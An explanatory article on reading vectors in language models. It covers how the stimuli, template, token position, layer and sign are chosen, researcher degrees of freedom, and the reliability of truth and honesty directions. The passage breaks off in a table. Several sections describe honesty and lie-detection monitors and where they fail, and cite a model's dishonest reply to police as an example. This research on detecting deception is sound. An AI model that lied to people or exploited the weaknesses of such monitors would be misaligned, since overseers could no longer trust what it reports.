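# How the choice of layer, token position and prompt template shapes reading-vector results

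## What a reading vector is and which choices produce it

A reading vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers use to score text for a concept such as truth, honesty, morality or utility. They feed the text to the model and take the list of numbers it computes at one internal point. The score is the dot product of that list with the vector. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. If some direction inside a model tracks whether a statement is true, a monitor built on it could flag falsehoods that look fine in the output.

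The choices that matter most in computing a reading vector are the fixed wording around each example text (the prompt template), the word or word fragment whose activation the researcher reads (the token position), and the processing step at which the researcher reads it (the layer). Theory gives little guidance on any of them, so researchers often try several settings and keep the one that scores best on the concept they want to study. This makes it hard to tell how much of a published score comes from the model and how much from the search over settings.

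### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, LLaMA-2, the 2023 Meta model family that supplied much of the early evidence on reading vectors, splits "truthfulness" into "truth", "ful" and "ness". A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the lists, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the running total for one token after one layer.

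The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model has 40 layers and produces one activation per token at each layer, so a 50-token text yields 2,000 activations of 5,120 numbers each. Scoring a text with a reading vector usually uses only one of them. In models of this kind, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only activations at the last token can reflect the whole text. Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, so most published evidence comes from open-weight models of about 2 to 70 billion parameters, and little comes from the largest commercial systems.

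The older way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that separates activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements. The probe scores an activation $x$ as $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ has one weight for each entry of the activation and $b$ is a constant that shifts the cut-off. The weights $w$ can serve as a reading vector.

Even small technical decisions, such as compressing activations before probing, limit what $w$ can be. Some probes in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) use only each activation's coordinates $z = W(x-\mu)$ along the top $k$ principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In the original space, such a probe has the weights $W^\top w_z$, where $w_z$ holds its weights on the compressed coordinates. Anything outside those $k$ components gets zero weight, so the probe will miss a concept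 that the model encodes in a direction with little variance.

Probes and reading vectors both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much stronger support for the weak version, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all of them are. A low score could therefore mean that the model does not encode the concept as a direction, or that the researcher read the wrong layer or token. Since the score alone is not enough to tell which, a careful researcher has good reason to keep trying settings.

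Researchers often judge a direction by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 3 and 2, and two false ones score 4 and 1. The true statement scores higher in four of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means perfect separation with the order reversed, and multiplying the vector by minus one turns it into 1.

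### Linear Artificial Tomography, step by step

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method for finding a reading vector in *Representation Engineering*. They call it Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with a brain scan. The method is to show the model stimuli that differ in the concept, record the model's activity, and fit a linear model to the recorded activity.

The researcher starts with a set $S$ of texts, called stimuli, that contain different amounts of the concept, and puts each one in a template $T_c$. The general template tells the model to consider the amount of the concept in the text, gives the text, and breaks off at "The amount of <concept> is". For utility, which roughly means how good a situation is for the person in it, Zou and colleagues used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and scenarios from the Utilitarianism task of the ETHICS dataset, which consists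 of pairs in which one scenario has greater utility. The user's message reads "Consider the happiness in the following scenario", followed by the scenario, and the model's reply opens with "The happiness of the scenario is". LAT needs only the activations at that point, so the model doesn't have to finish the sentence.

Researchers choose both the wording of the template and the stimuli. The template above uses "happiness" to stand for utility, while the morality template refers to the "acceptability" of an action. Leaving out the template greatly reduces accuracy on utility. Zou and colleagues say that between 5 and 128 stimuli typically suffice, and that unlabelled or model-written ones can work. They tried three sets on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions: fifty examples from a science exam dataset called ARC-Challenge, five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B,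 and six sample questions that come with the benchmark. The gap between the best and worst sets was 3.9 percentage points for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models and 4.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Results from repeated runs with the exam questions had a standard deviation of about four points.

**The activations.** The researcher runs the model $M$ on every wrapped stimulus and keeps the activation at one position:

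$$A_c = \{\, \mathrm{Rep}(M, T_c(s_i))[-1] \;:\; s_i \in S \,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Rep}$ returns the activations at all token positions and $[-1]$ picks the last. In the utility template, that token is "is". Zou and colleagues also consider the token that names the concept, "happiness", six places from the end. Reading there can make the scores more robust to misleading prompts.

The formula has no index for the layer. In practice, researchers repeat the procedure at each layer, which produces one candidate vector per layer (40 for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B). They must then choose which to use.

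For processes such as lying, which Zou and colleagues call functions, the template instead pairs two instructions, such as pretending to be an honest person and pretending to be a dishonest one. The researcher records the activation at every token of the response under each instruction. The next step uses the differences $h^{+}_k - h^{-}_k$, where $h^{+}_k$ and $h^{-}_k$ are the activations at the response's $k$-th token under the two instructions.

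**The pairs.** Next the researcher groups the stimuli in twos, subtracts one activation $H$ from the other, and normalises the difference:

$$D(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \mathrm{normalize}\big(H(s_i) - H(s_{i+1})\big)$$

Two stimuli in the same template share most of their content. Subtraction cancels what they share, leaving the difference in the concept and any other differences between them, such as length or topic. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough. For the concept of power, though, they paired stimuli using labelled rankings and found that larger gaps in power gave vectors that generalised better.

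The order within each pair also matters, because principal component analysis (PCA), the next step, begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. Each difference can be written as $\delta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\delta$ is the part due to the concept and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. If every pair puts the high-concept text first, the average contains $\delta$, so the subtraction removes it and only the $\varepsilon_i$ remain. If half the pairs put that text second, the average is close to zero and $\delta$ remains as variation among the differences. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad about a software library for extracting such vectors, describes a case where one fixed positive prompt was paired with varying negative ones, and the library returned a direction with almost no relation to the concept. For functions, Zou and colleagues multiply the $i$-th difference by $(-1)^i$,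 which flips every other pair and avoids the problem.

**The linear model.** The reading vector is the first principal component of the differences, the unit direction along which they vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u^\top (D_i - \bar D)\big)^2$$

PCA can be replaced by other linear models, and Zou and colleagues compare it with four alternatives on utility: K-means clustering, the difference between the average high-utility and average low-utility activations, the difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate", and logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. Logistic regression was the most accurate at telling the scenarios apart, but adding its direction to the model's activations to change the generated text, a technique called steering, had little or no effect. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did well at both classification and steering, but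 removing it from the activations did not noticeably lower accuracy. The difference of averages did best across classification, steering and removal. Choosing a linear model by classification accuracy alone would therefore have selected the only direction that hardly affected the model's behaviour.

PCA doesn't determine the sign of a reading vector, because $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variance. To decide which direction means "more utility", Zou and colleagues compare the stimuli's scores with their labels and flip the vector if needed. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, panda-guard's adaptation of their released code, counts how often the example with the positive label has the highest score in its group at each layer and how often it has the lowest. It flips the vector if the lowest score is more frequent.

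Choosing the sign from labelled examples is harmless as long as nobody reports accuracy on those same examples. If the sign of a random direction is chosen to fit five labelled pairs, the direction orders 69% of those pairs correctly on average, but only 50% of new pairs.

**The score.** For a new text $x$ in the template, the researcher normalises the activation in the same way as before and takes the dot product:

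$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \mathrm{Rep}(M, x)^\top v$$

An emotion dataset in the same paper includes the sentences "You find a street musician playing your favorite song perfectly" and "Finding a worm in your apple". To score them, the researcher puts each into the utility template, reads the activation at "is", and takes its dot product with $v$. If the scores were 1.9 and −0.4 (invented numbers), LAT would rank the musician scenario as happier. On the ETHICS utility pairs, LAT was 81.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

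In the panda-guard code, normalisation includes subtracting the average training activation $\mu$ before scoring. Since $(x-\mu)^\top v = x^\top v - \mu^\top v$, this shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change rankings and therefore doesn't change AUROC. It does affect classification of single texts by whether their score is above zero.

### How unsupervised is it?

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised, which is fair for the direction at a given layer, since PCA uses no labels. On the question-answering benchmarks, they report using labels afterwards only "to identify the layer and direction for reporting the results". For TruthfulQA with exam questions as stimuli, they use 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer. For probability and risk, they use 25 labelled pairs to choose the layer. When the stimuli are the six sample questions that come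 with TruthfulQA, the same six also serve as the validation set.

Choosing one of 40 layers and one of two signs selects among 80 candidates. This is much less supervision than a linear probe gets on the 13-billion-parameter model, where it fits 5,120 weights to the labels. But the choice still depends on scores on the target concept, and those scores are noisy with 25 examples.

The recipe also fails occasionally. On five question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues averaged ten runs, each with a fresh sample of 3 to 25 stimuli, and they warn that a small fraction of runs may score far below the average. They attribute the low scores to stimuli that happen to differ in some superficial feature, which the first principal component picks up. This is to be expected with so few examples and thousands of dimensions.

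Two other papers suggest what such features could be. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that at layer 0, the first layer, of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the first principal component of differences between words mainly encodes the difference in length between their last tokens. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), a plot of the top two principal components of prompt activations was enough to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, in both of the tasks shown. These results show that the largest source of variance in a set of activations can be something nobody meant to study, though they don't prove that length or formatting spoiled the LAT runs.

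### Researcher degrees of freedom

A researcher who gets one of these bad runs could reasonably draw new stimuli, read a different layer, or conclude that the model does not represent the concept. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many such decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data, including whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, and which measures to combine. Researchers rarely make all of these decisions beforehand. Commonly they explore the alternatives and report what worked.

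LAT involves seven such decisions: the stimuli, the template, the token position, the layer, the pairing, the linear model and the sign. Using only options that appear in Zou and colleagues' paper, a researcher can choose among 40 layers, two token positions, a template or none, five linear models and three stimulus sets. That gives 2,400 ways to produce a reading vector for one concept in one model, not counting rewordings of the template.

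Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of much smaller freedoms in analysis. A significance test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no effect. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no effect and analysed each as a flexible researcher might. Each freedom alone raised the false-alarm rate: choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised it to 9.5%, adding ten observations per group when the first test found no significant effect to 7.7%, the option to control for gender to 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%.

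They also ran a real experiment and "showed" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger ($p = .040$). Every statement in the short write-up was true, but it left out a third song and a long list of other measures. It also didn't mention that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, or that the effect was not significant without controlling for the age of each participant's father ($p = .33$).

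Simmons and colleagues attribute such exploration to real ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish to find something, not to malicious intent. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the same problem can arise even when a researcher tries only one analysis. They write a result as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ represents all the analysis choices. A researcher who fixes $\phi$ in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$. One who runs every analysis and reports the best computes $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$, which is usually called fishing. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither and instead compute $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single analysis whose details would have been different had the data been different.

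A researcher might look for honesty at the last token and get an AUROC near 0.55 at every layer, then try the token naming the concept, which can also carry a good signal, and report the 0.80 found there. Each step is reasonable and has a published precedent. But the reported figure is in effect the better of two, because the researcher would have stopped at the last token if it had given 0.80. Gelman and Loken regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", and to a degree "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they did not search through many analyses conclude that the problem is not theirs. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) makes the same case about research on language-processing systems.

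Gelman and Loken's warning about significance tests may not carry over fully to accuracies. They concede that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. An accuracy of 81% on utility, against 50% for guessing, is a large difference that forking paths alone are unlikely to have produced. Forking paths could more easily explain a narrow lead. Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples and answers. On the RACE reading-comprehension benchmark, LAT led by 60.3% to 49.5%, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it led by 68.7% to 67.9%. That 0.8-point lead is about a fifth of the difference that changing the stimulus set made on TruthfulQA.

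## Choosing the prompt template

Wrapping each statement in a question can produce a reading vector nearly at right angles to the one obtained without the question, even with the same model, layer and labelled statements. This change sometimes hardly affects the scores, but sometimes it determines whether the vector works on a new kind of statement.

### How the surrounding words reach the activation

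If a researcher feeds the model only the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." and reads the activation at the full stop, the model is at that point predicting how the text continues, perhaps with another sentence about Paris. Whether the statement is true matters little to that prediction. If the researcher instead puts "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it, the likely next words at the colon are "Yes" and "No", and the model can't predict well between them without some internal signal of whether the statement is true.

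Template words before the stimulus can change the activation at every stimulus token, because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Words after the stimulus leave those activations unchanged, but they add new tokens and so change which token LAT reads, since it reads the last one by default.

A prompt template can put words $p$ before the stimulus $s$ and words $q$ after it. The activation is $h(s)$ for a bare statement, $h(p,s)$ with a question in front, and $h(p,s,q)$ with the full template. A comparison of $h(s)$ with $h(p,s,q)$ therefore varies both the wording and the token position.

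### Concept templates

The general LAT template has the model consider the amount of a concept in a text, and Zou and colleagues name a different concept for each dataset. They use "happiness" for utility, "acceptability" for morality, "truthfulness" for TruthfulQA, "correctness" for the ARC science questions and "plausibility" for CommonsenseQA. The ARC template ends with the unfinished sentence "The probability of the answer being correct is", and the CommonsenseQA template adds the phrase "Based on commonsense reasoning". The morality and power templates drop the unfinished sentence at the end, so their last token belongs to the formatting that opens the model's reply.

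"Truthfulness", "correctness" and "plausibility" each suit their dataset, but they don't mean the same thing. TruthfulQA's wrong answers sound plausible, so a vector that tracked plausibility alone should do badly on it. Zou and colleagues describe template design as specific to each task, within a general style, so a researcher could try all three words on one dataset and keep the best.

Their evidence that the template matters is a large drop in utility accuracy without it, though they give no figure in the text. Without the template, the last token is the end of the scenario, so removing the template both takes away the request to consider happiness and changes the token where the reading is taken. The comparison is therefore confounded, since either change could explain the drop.

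A smaller change in wording can also lower accuracy. Zou and colleagues extracted vectors with the normal template, then tested them on prompts with an added sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer and says they are curious what the model thinks. For LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, read at the last token, the vectors' accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.7% on utility and from 66.2% to 49.6% on the harder ARC questions. The accuracy of the model's own verbal ratings fell more, from 78.7% to 66.6% on utility and from 61.1% to 39.8% on ARC.

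### Role templates

For honesty, Zou and colleagues use a pair of instructions that tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. In both conditions the model's reply is a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset of simple true and false sentences. The resulting vector distinguished the two conditions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy.

The 90% score is weaker evidence than it looks. The two conditions contain the same true statement and differ only in the instruction, so any lasting trace of the word "honest" or "dishonest" is enough to tell them apart. Neither condition contains a lie. The score shows that the model represents the role it has been given, and a vector that captured only that role, and nothing about lying, could score just as well.

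Better evidence must come from texts with no such instruction. Zou and colleagues applied honesty vectors to two replies by Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. In one, the model admits to a teacher that it copied a friend's homework. In the other, it has killed someone, doesn't want to get caught, and tells the police it acted in self-defence. The second reply shows far more "dishonest" activity, but the replies also differ in topic, seriousness and emotional tone, so the comparison can't isolate honesty. A detector built from the same scores also responded when a model only speculated about the consequences of lying. Zou and colleagues interpret this as the detector picking up activity associated with the act of lying, and they concede that it complicates lie detection. A vector for the topic of deception would behave the same way.

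Their steering result is the best reason in the paper to think that role templates capture more than the role. They extracted a vector using a second pair of instructions, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", with ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to TruthfulQA. Adding this vector to the activations raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion one. Telling the model directly to be more truthful had not raised accuracy, so if the vector carried only the instruction, adding it should not have helped either. This isn't decisive, because adding a vector may simply affect the model more strongly than a sentence in the prompt does.

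Zou and colleagues use two kinds of template for morality. One asks the model to consider the acceptability of an action, and the other asks it to pretend to be "a highly moral" or "immoral" person. They suggest the first for monitoring the model's judgements of morally significant scenarios, and found that the second works better for tracking its own inclination to act immorally, although the second also gave false positives on the phrase "use the gun" in harmless replies. Describing a vector as a model's "morality vector" is therefore incomplete without the template used to obtain it.

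### A bare statement against a question

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) changed the template while keeping the statements fixed. They built nine tasks from arithmetic and facts about cities, ordered roughly by how many steps the model needs to check a statement.

| Task | What checking requires | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
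| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany. |
| F5 | Counting for two countries over six cities | Of six listed cities, 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. |
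| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The model can solve F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 examples, half of them true, split 70% for training and 30% for testing. The answers in false equations are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to spot them.

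They tested four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, and give the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At every layer they trained a linear probe on the activation at the final token and took its weights as the truth direction. For one set of probes the prompt was the bare statement, and for another it was the statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. Three other templates asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, whether the model could evaluate the statement's truthfulness, and, for equations, whether the model could evaluate the expression's correctness.

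To compare two directions they used cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v^\top w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value near zero means two directions are about as different as random ones.

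Whether the prompt included a question affected the directions far more than how the question was worded. On the factual retrieval tasks, F0 to F2, directions from the bare statement and from the question were almost orthogonal. On the counting and arithmetic tasks, their similarity was also low in the early and middle layers but rose in the last ones. Directions from differently worded questions were highly similar to one another.

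### How much the angle matters

Two vectors with a near-zero cosine can both separate true statements from false ones. Suppose activations had just two entries, and every true statement gave (1, 1) and every false one (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each ranks every true statement above every false one. In a real case, F0 has 1,116 training statements in 4,096 dimensions, so a great many directions separate the training examples, and a slight change in the activations can move the probe's direction a long way.

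The more useful test is to train a probe on bare statements and apply it to the same kind of statement inside the question. Poulis and colleagues did this for every task. The arithmetic probes lost some AUROC but didn't collapse. Their largest drop was for A1 at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even on its own template. F0 and F1 probes dropped sharply at particular layers, and probes for F3 to F5 showed a large gap throughout. The orthogonal directions on simple facts therefore overstate the damage at some layers and describe it fairly at others. (The layer has a large effect of its own in this study.)

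The template also changes which tasks a probe can transfer to. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on arithmetic and tested them on F0 to F2, all at layer 25. With bare statements, the A1 probe averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks, and the A2 probe transferred only weakly. With a question in the template, A1 rose to 1.0 and A2 to 0.96. A researcher using A2 probes would therefore lean towards concluding that arithmetic and geography share a truth direction if the template included a question, and against it if the template used bare statements. Both designs are defensible, and earlier work on truth directions mostly used the bare statement.

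The gain isn't universal. With the question template, the probe could detect truth only at later layers, especially for F3, and its best score was sometimes lower. With "Is the following correct?", transfer from arithmetic improved except for the A3 probe, which reached only 0.59 on its own test set. Probes transferred less well to facts with the template worded for arithmetic than with the more general questions. Transfer to the counting tasks F3, F4 and F5 stayed low in all four models, whichever template was used. The gain appeared for probes trained on arithmetic in the Llama models, but mostly for probes trained on counting in the Gemma models.

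### Which part of the template does the work

The bare statement ends in a full stop and the question template ends in a colon, which alone could produce different directions because the probe reads the final token. Poulis and colleagues tested this by replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop. They also ran three other controls, two of which replaced the question with a sentence unrelated to truth.

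| Words before the statement | Words after it | Direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | Low similarity, almost orthogonal on F0 to F2 |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | Practically the same as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? | none | Highly similar |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | Low similarity, but higher than with the question |
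| Green table running bright. | Answer: | Low similarity, but higher than with the question |

The punctuation mark made little difference. Surprisingly, when the question came before the statement and nothing followed it (third row), $h(p,s)$ gave nearly the same direction as the bare statement, $h(s)$. Only $h(p,s,q)$ gave a new direction.

This complicates the paper's headline claim that instructions cause the change. An instruction without "Answer:" after the statement barely changed the direction. "Answer:" after a nonsense sentence rotated it considerably but did not improve transfer as the question did. The most natural reading is that the cue creates a place where the model prepares a reply, and the question determines what the reply is about. No control adds only "Answer:" to a bare statement, which would show the effect of the cue alone.

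Much of what looks like an effect of the template's wording is an effect of where the researcher reads the activations. When a template comparison doesn't hold the reading point fixed, as in Zou and colleagues' utility test, it is unclear which of the two caused a difference in results.

### Does a relevant template read better?

Most researchers assume that a template about a concept will bring out that concept. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested this with 26 templates on three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They wrote five templates for each of four tasks (detecting toxic comments, sentiment, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another). They also included five templates made of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and the unmodified text. They then trained probes for each task on activations from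 relevant, irrelevant and nonsensical templates.

The researchers expected relevant templates to work best but found no consistent pattern. On the toxicity and film-review datasets, BERT generally improved with any template, including the random words, while GPT-2 got worse. On topic classification, even the relevant template did not significantly improve BERT's results. In some cases, a template for an unrelated task improved the probe and a relevant one made it worse.

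It is doubtful how far this carries over to LAT. These models have a few hundred million parameters, and none were trained to follow instructions, so they processed a question like any other text. Most of the templates also added words only before the text, an arrangement that barely changed the directions in Poulis and colleagues' control. And the main results average activations over many tokens, while LAT reads one. Still, the study is a good reason to include a nonsense template as a baseline, to check whether a careful question does better than random words.

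### Multiple-choice templates in steering

Researchers who steer models ran into template problems earlier. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied a method that puts a question to the model with two options, labelled (A) and (B), and reads the activation at the chosen option. If $a(x,y_+)$ is the activation when question $x$ ends in the option showing the behaviour, and $a(x,y_-)$ the activation for the other option, the steering vector is the average difference over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

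$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\big]$$

$v$ could pick up the difference between the letters, so Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where relevant. Half the differences then contain A minus B and half contain B minus A, and these cancel in the average.

Steering often depends on the letter of the intended option, even when the data is balanced between A and B. Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, for 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the intended option rose. The models were easier to steer when the intended option was B on a dataset about corrigibility, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. In some datasets these template features explained a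 large part of the variation between questions, and in several, steering lowered the preference for the intended option on almost half the questions. Balancing the data removes the letter from the vector but doesn't change how the model responds to the vector, so Tan and colleagues say that simple debiasing won't fix this bias.

This finding is about steering, and a reading vector doesn't need the model to respond to anything. But their broader concern still applies: a vector extracted through a template may not correspond to the intended concept, even after the usual precautions.

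They also changed the prompts around the questions, adding system or user messages that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked with the original prompt mostly worked with the new ones, though steering was somewhat weaker on average. The rank correlation between results with the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. For several concepts, however, the vectors were brittle to reasonable changes in the prompt.

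Two later studies of the same kind of vector compared templates. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors with seven prompt types. All seven had the intended effect on average, but with high variance, and none clearly worked best, though the vectors often pointed in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also trained vectors on seven prompt types and found that the sizes of their effects on behaviour were highly correlated even when their directions differed. It concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from the model's underlying representation of a behaviour, not from the wording of the prompt.

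That is the strongest evidence against worrying about templates, and it fits the two-dimensional example above, where different vectors can do the same job. However, extending it to reading without a check would be a mistake. If a behaviour is equally hard to steer with two prompt types, the effect sizes will agree, but that agreement doesn't show whether scores from one template hold up on text in another. Poulis and colleagues measured this and found that the scores did not hold up for the counting tasks.

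### Rewording the stimulus itself

A researcher can change the wording without changing the template by rewriting the stimuli. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, French and Spanish translation, and the inverted word order of Yoda from Star Wars. They also negated statements, which flips the label. They measured how well a probe could separate true from false at the last token in ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

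They trained new probes on each altered set, so the test isn't whether an old vector survives a change of wording. A drop means that the altered activations separate true from false less well, even for a probe fitted to them. To put the alterations on one scale they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

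A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty per token is the same as if ten tokens were equally likely.

On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. This happened with linear probes, with small neural networks, and when the researchers asked the model whether the statement was true. The same happened on three other datasets, including TruthfulQA. Size didn't prevent the decline. With the neural-network probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama declined most steeply, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 hardly declined. The decline was no flatter when the test included only questions the model answers correctly.

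Negation and translation behaved differently from the other alterations. Negation did no harm once the probe had trained on negated examples. Translation lowered AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would predict, but translation software errors may explain part of this, since a mistranslated statement can end up with the wrong label. Heavy typos may also make labels unreliable, because a garbled city name may leave no fact to check.

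Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are artificial. They would have preferred natural paraphrases, but found it hard to generate ones that reliably keep the meaning and still differ enough from ordinary text. Their result therefore applies more to noisy or unusual stimuli than to a researcher's choice between two sensible phrasings. The most direct evidence on that choice comes from Poulis and colleagues, whose differently worded questions agreed closely across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, tested on statements about cities and sums.

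## Choosing the token position

The "Answer:" cue in Poulis and colleagues' templates seems to have changed the truth direction by adding a new token position to read from, whichever punctuation mark was there. Every prompt has many positions to read from, and researchers have chosen several different ones.

### What one position can hold

An activation can't depend on later tokens, so some positions come too early to show the concept. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the activations at "is" are identical, so no vector can separate the true sentence from the false one there. A researcher who wants to know whether an answer is right has to read activations at the answer or later.

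Training also constrains what the activation at each token contains, because the model learns to use it to predict the next token. After "truth" in "truthfulness", the next token is almost certainly "ful", and predicting it doesn't require judging whether the text is true. But later tokens can draw on the activation at "truth", so training may leave useful information there too. Reasoning from the training objective therefore suggests some plausible positions but can't rank them.

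### Five ways to read

| Position | What the researcher reads | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The end of the prompt, such as "is" in the utility template | The judgement is there because the model's next word depends on it |
| Concept token | The word that names the concept, such as "happiness" | Naming the concept brings the judgement into that word's activation |
| Mean | The average over the prompt or the reply | The signal is spread over many tokens and has the same sign at most of them |
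| Every reply token | One score for each token the model writes | The process, such as lying, is at work throughout the reply |
| Exact answer | The words that decide whether an answer is right | The signal is concentrated where the answer appears |

For functions, Zou and colleagues score every token in the reply, because the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a word. For concepts, they read the last token by default, but in encoder models such as DeBERTa they read the concept token instead. These models learn by filling in hidden words, and their activations can depend on the words on both sides, so the last token has no special advantage.

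A concept's name can also span several tokens. For "truthfulness", they suggest reading the most representative token, for example "truth", or averaging over the tokens.

Averaging works the same way whether the researcher averages the activations or the scores, because the dot product is linear:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^\top v = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big)^\top v$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the concept raises the score by 2 at three tokens of a 60-token prompt and doesn't change it at the others, the mean rises by 0.1. In a 600-token prompt, the same change raises the mean by 0.01. Every ordinary word also contributes a small score, so the mean can separate two sets of texts just because they differ in vocabulary or topic.

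Scoring every reply token avoids this dilution, but a monitor that judges whole replies still has to combine the scores. Taking the highest score penalises long replies. If the scores were pure noise from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 40 would average about 2.2 and the highest of 400 about 3.0. Zou and colleagues' lie detector sums scores over the middle 20 layers at each token but doesn't combine them across tokens. Their comparison of an honest and a dishonest reply covers only the first 40 tokens of each.

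Each token's score needs its own interpretation. In one example from Representation Engineering, the model says it received a D- on an exam, which looks honest. But at that token the model gave a probability of 39.8% to "D" and 37.3% to "C", which the paper takes as a sign of potential dishonesty. If that is right, a token's score may reflect words the model could have written as well as the one it wrote.

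### Last token or concept token?

Zou and colleagues compared the last token with the tokens six, seven and eight places from the end, which they say are "ness", "ful" and "truth" in the question-answering prompts. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and tested the vectors on both normal prompts and misleading ones, in which the user suggests a random answer. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, in per cent and averaged over 15 runs, for vectors extracted from the ARC exam questions. Each cell gives the normal prompts first and the misleading ones second.

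| Position | Token | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | is | 53.9 → 37.9 | 49.7 → 37.8 | 64.3 → 58.1 |
| −6 | ness | 43.9 → 43.6 | 44.1 → 39.0 | 61.8 → 49.9 |
| −7 | ful | 52.4 → 51.8 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 60.4 → 56.6 |
| −8 | truth | 52.0 → 49.2 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 69.5 → 63.1 |

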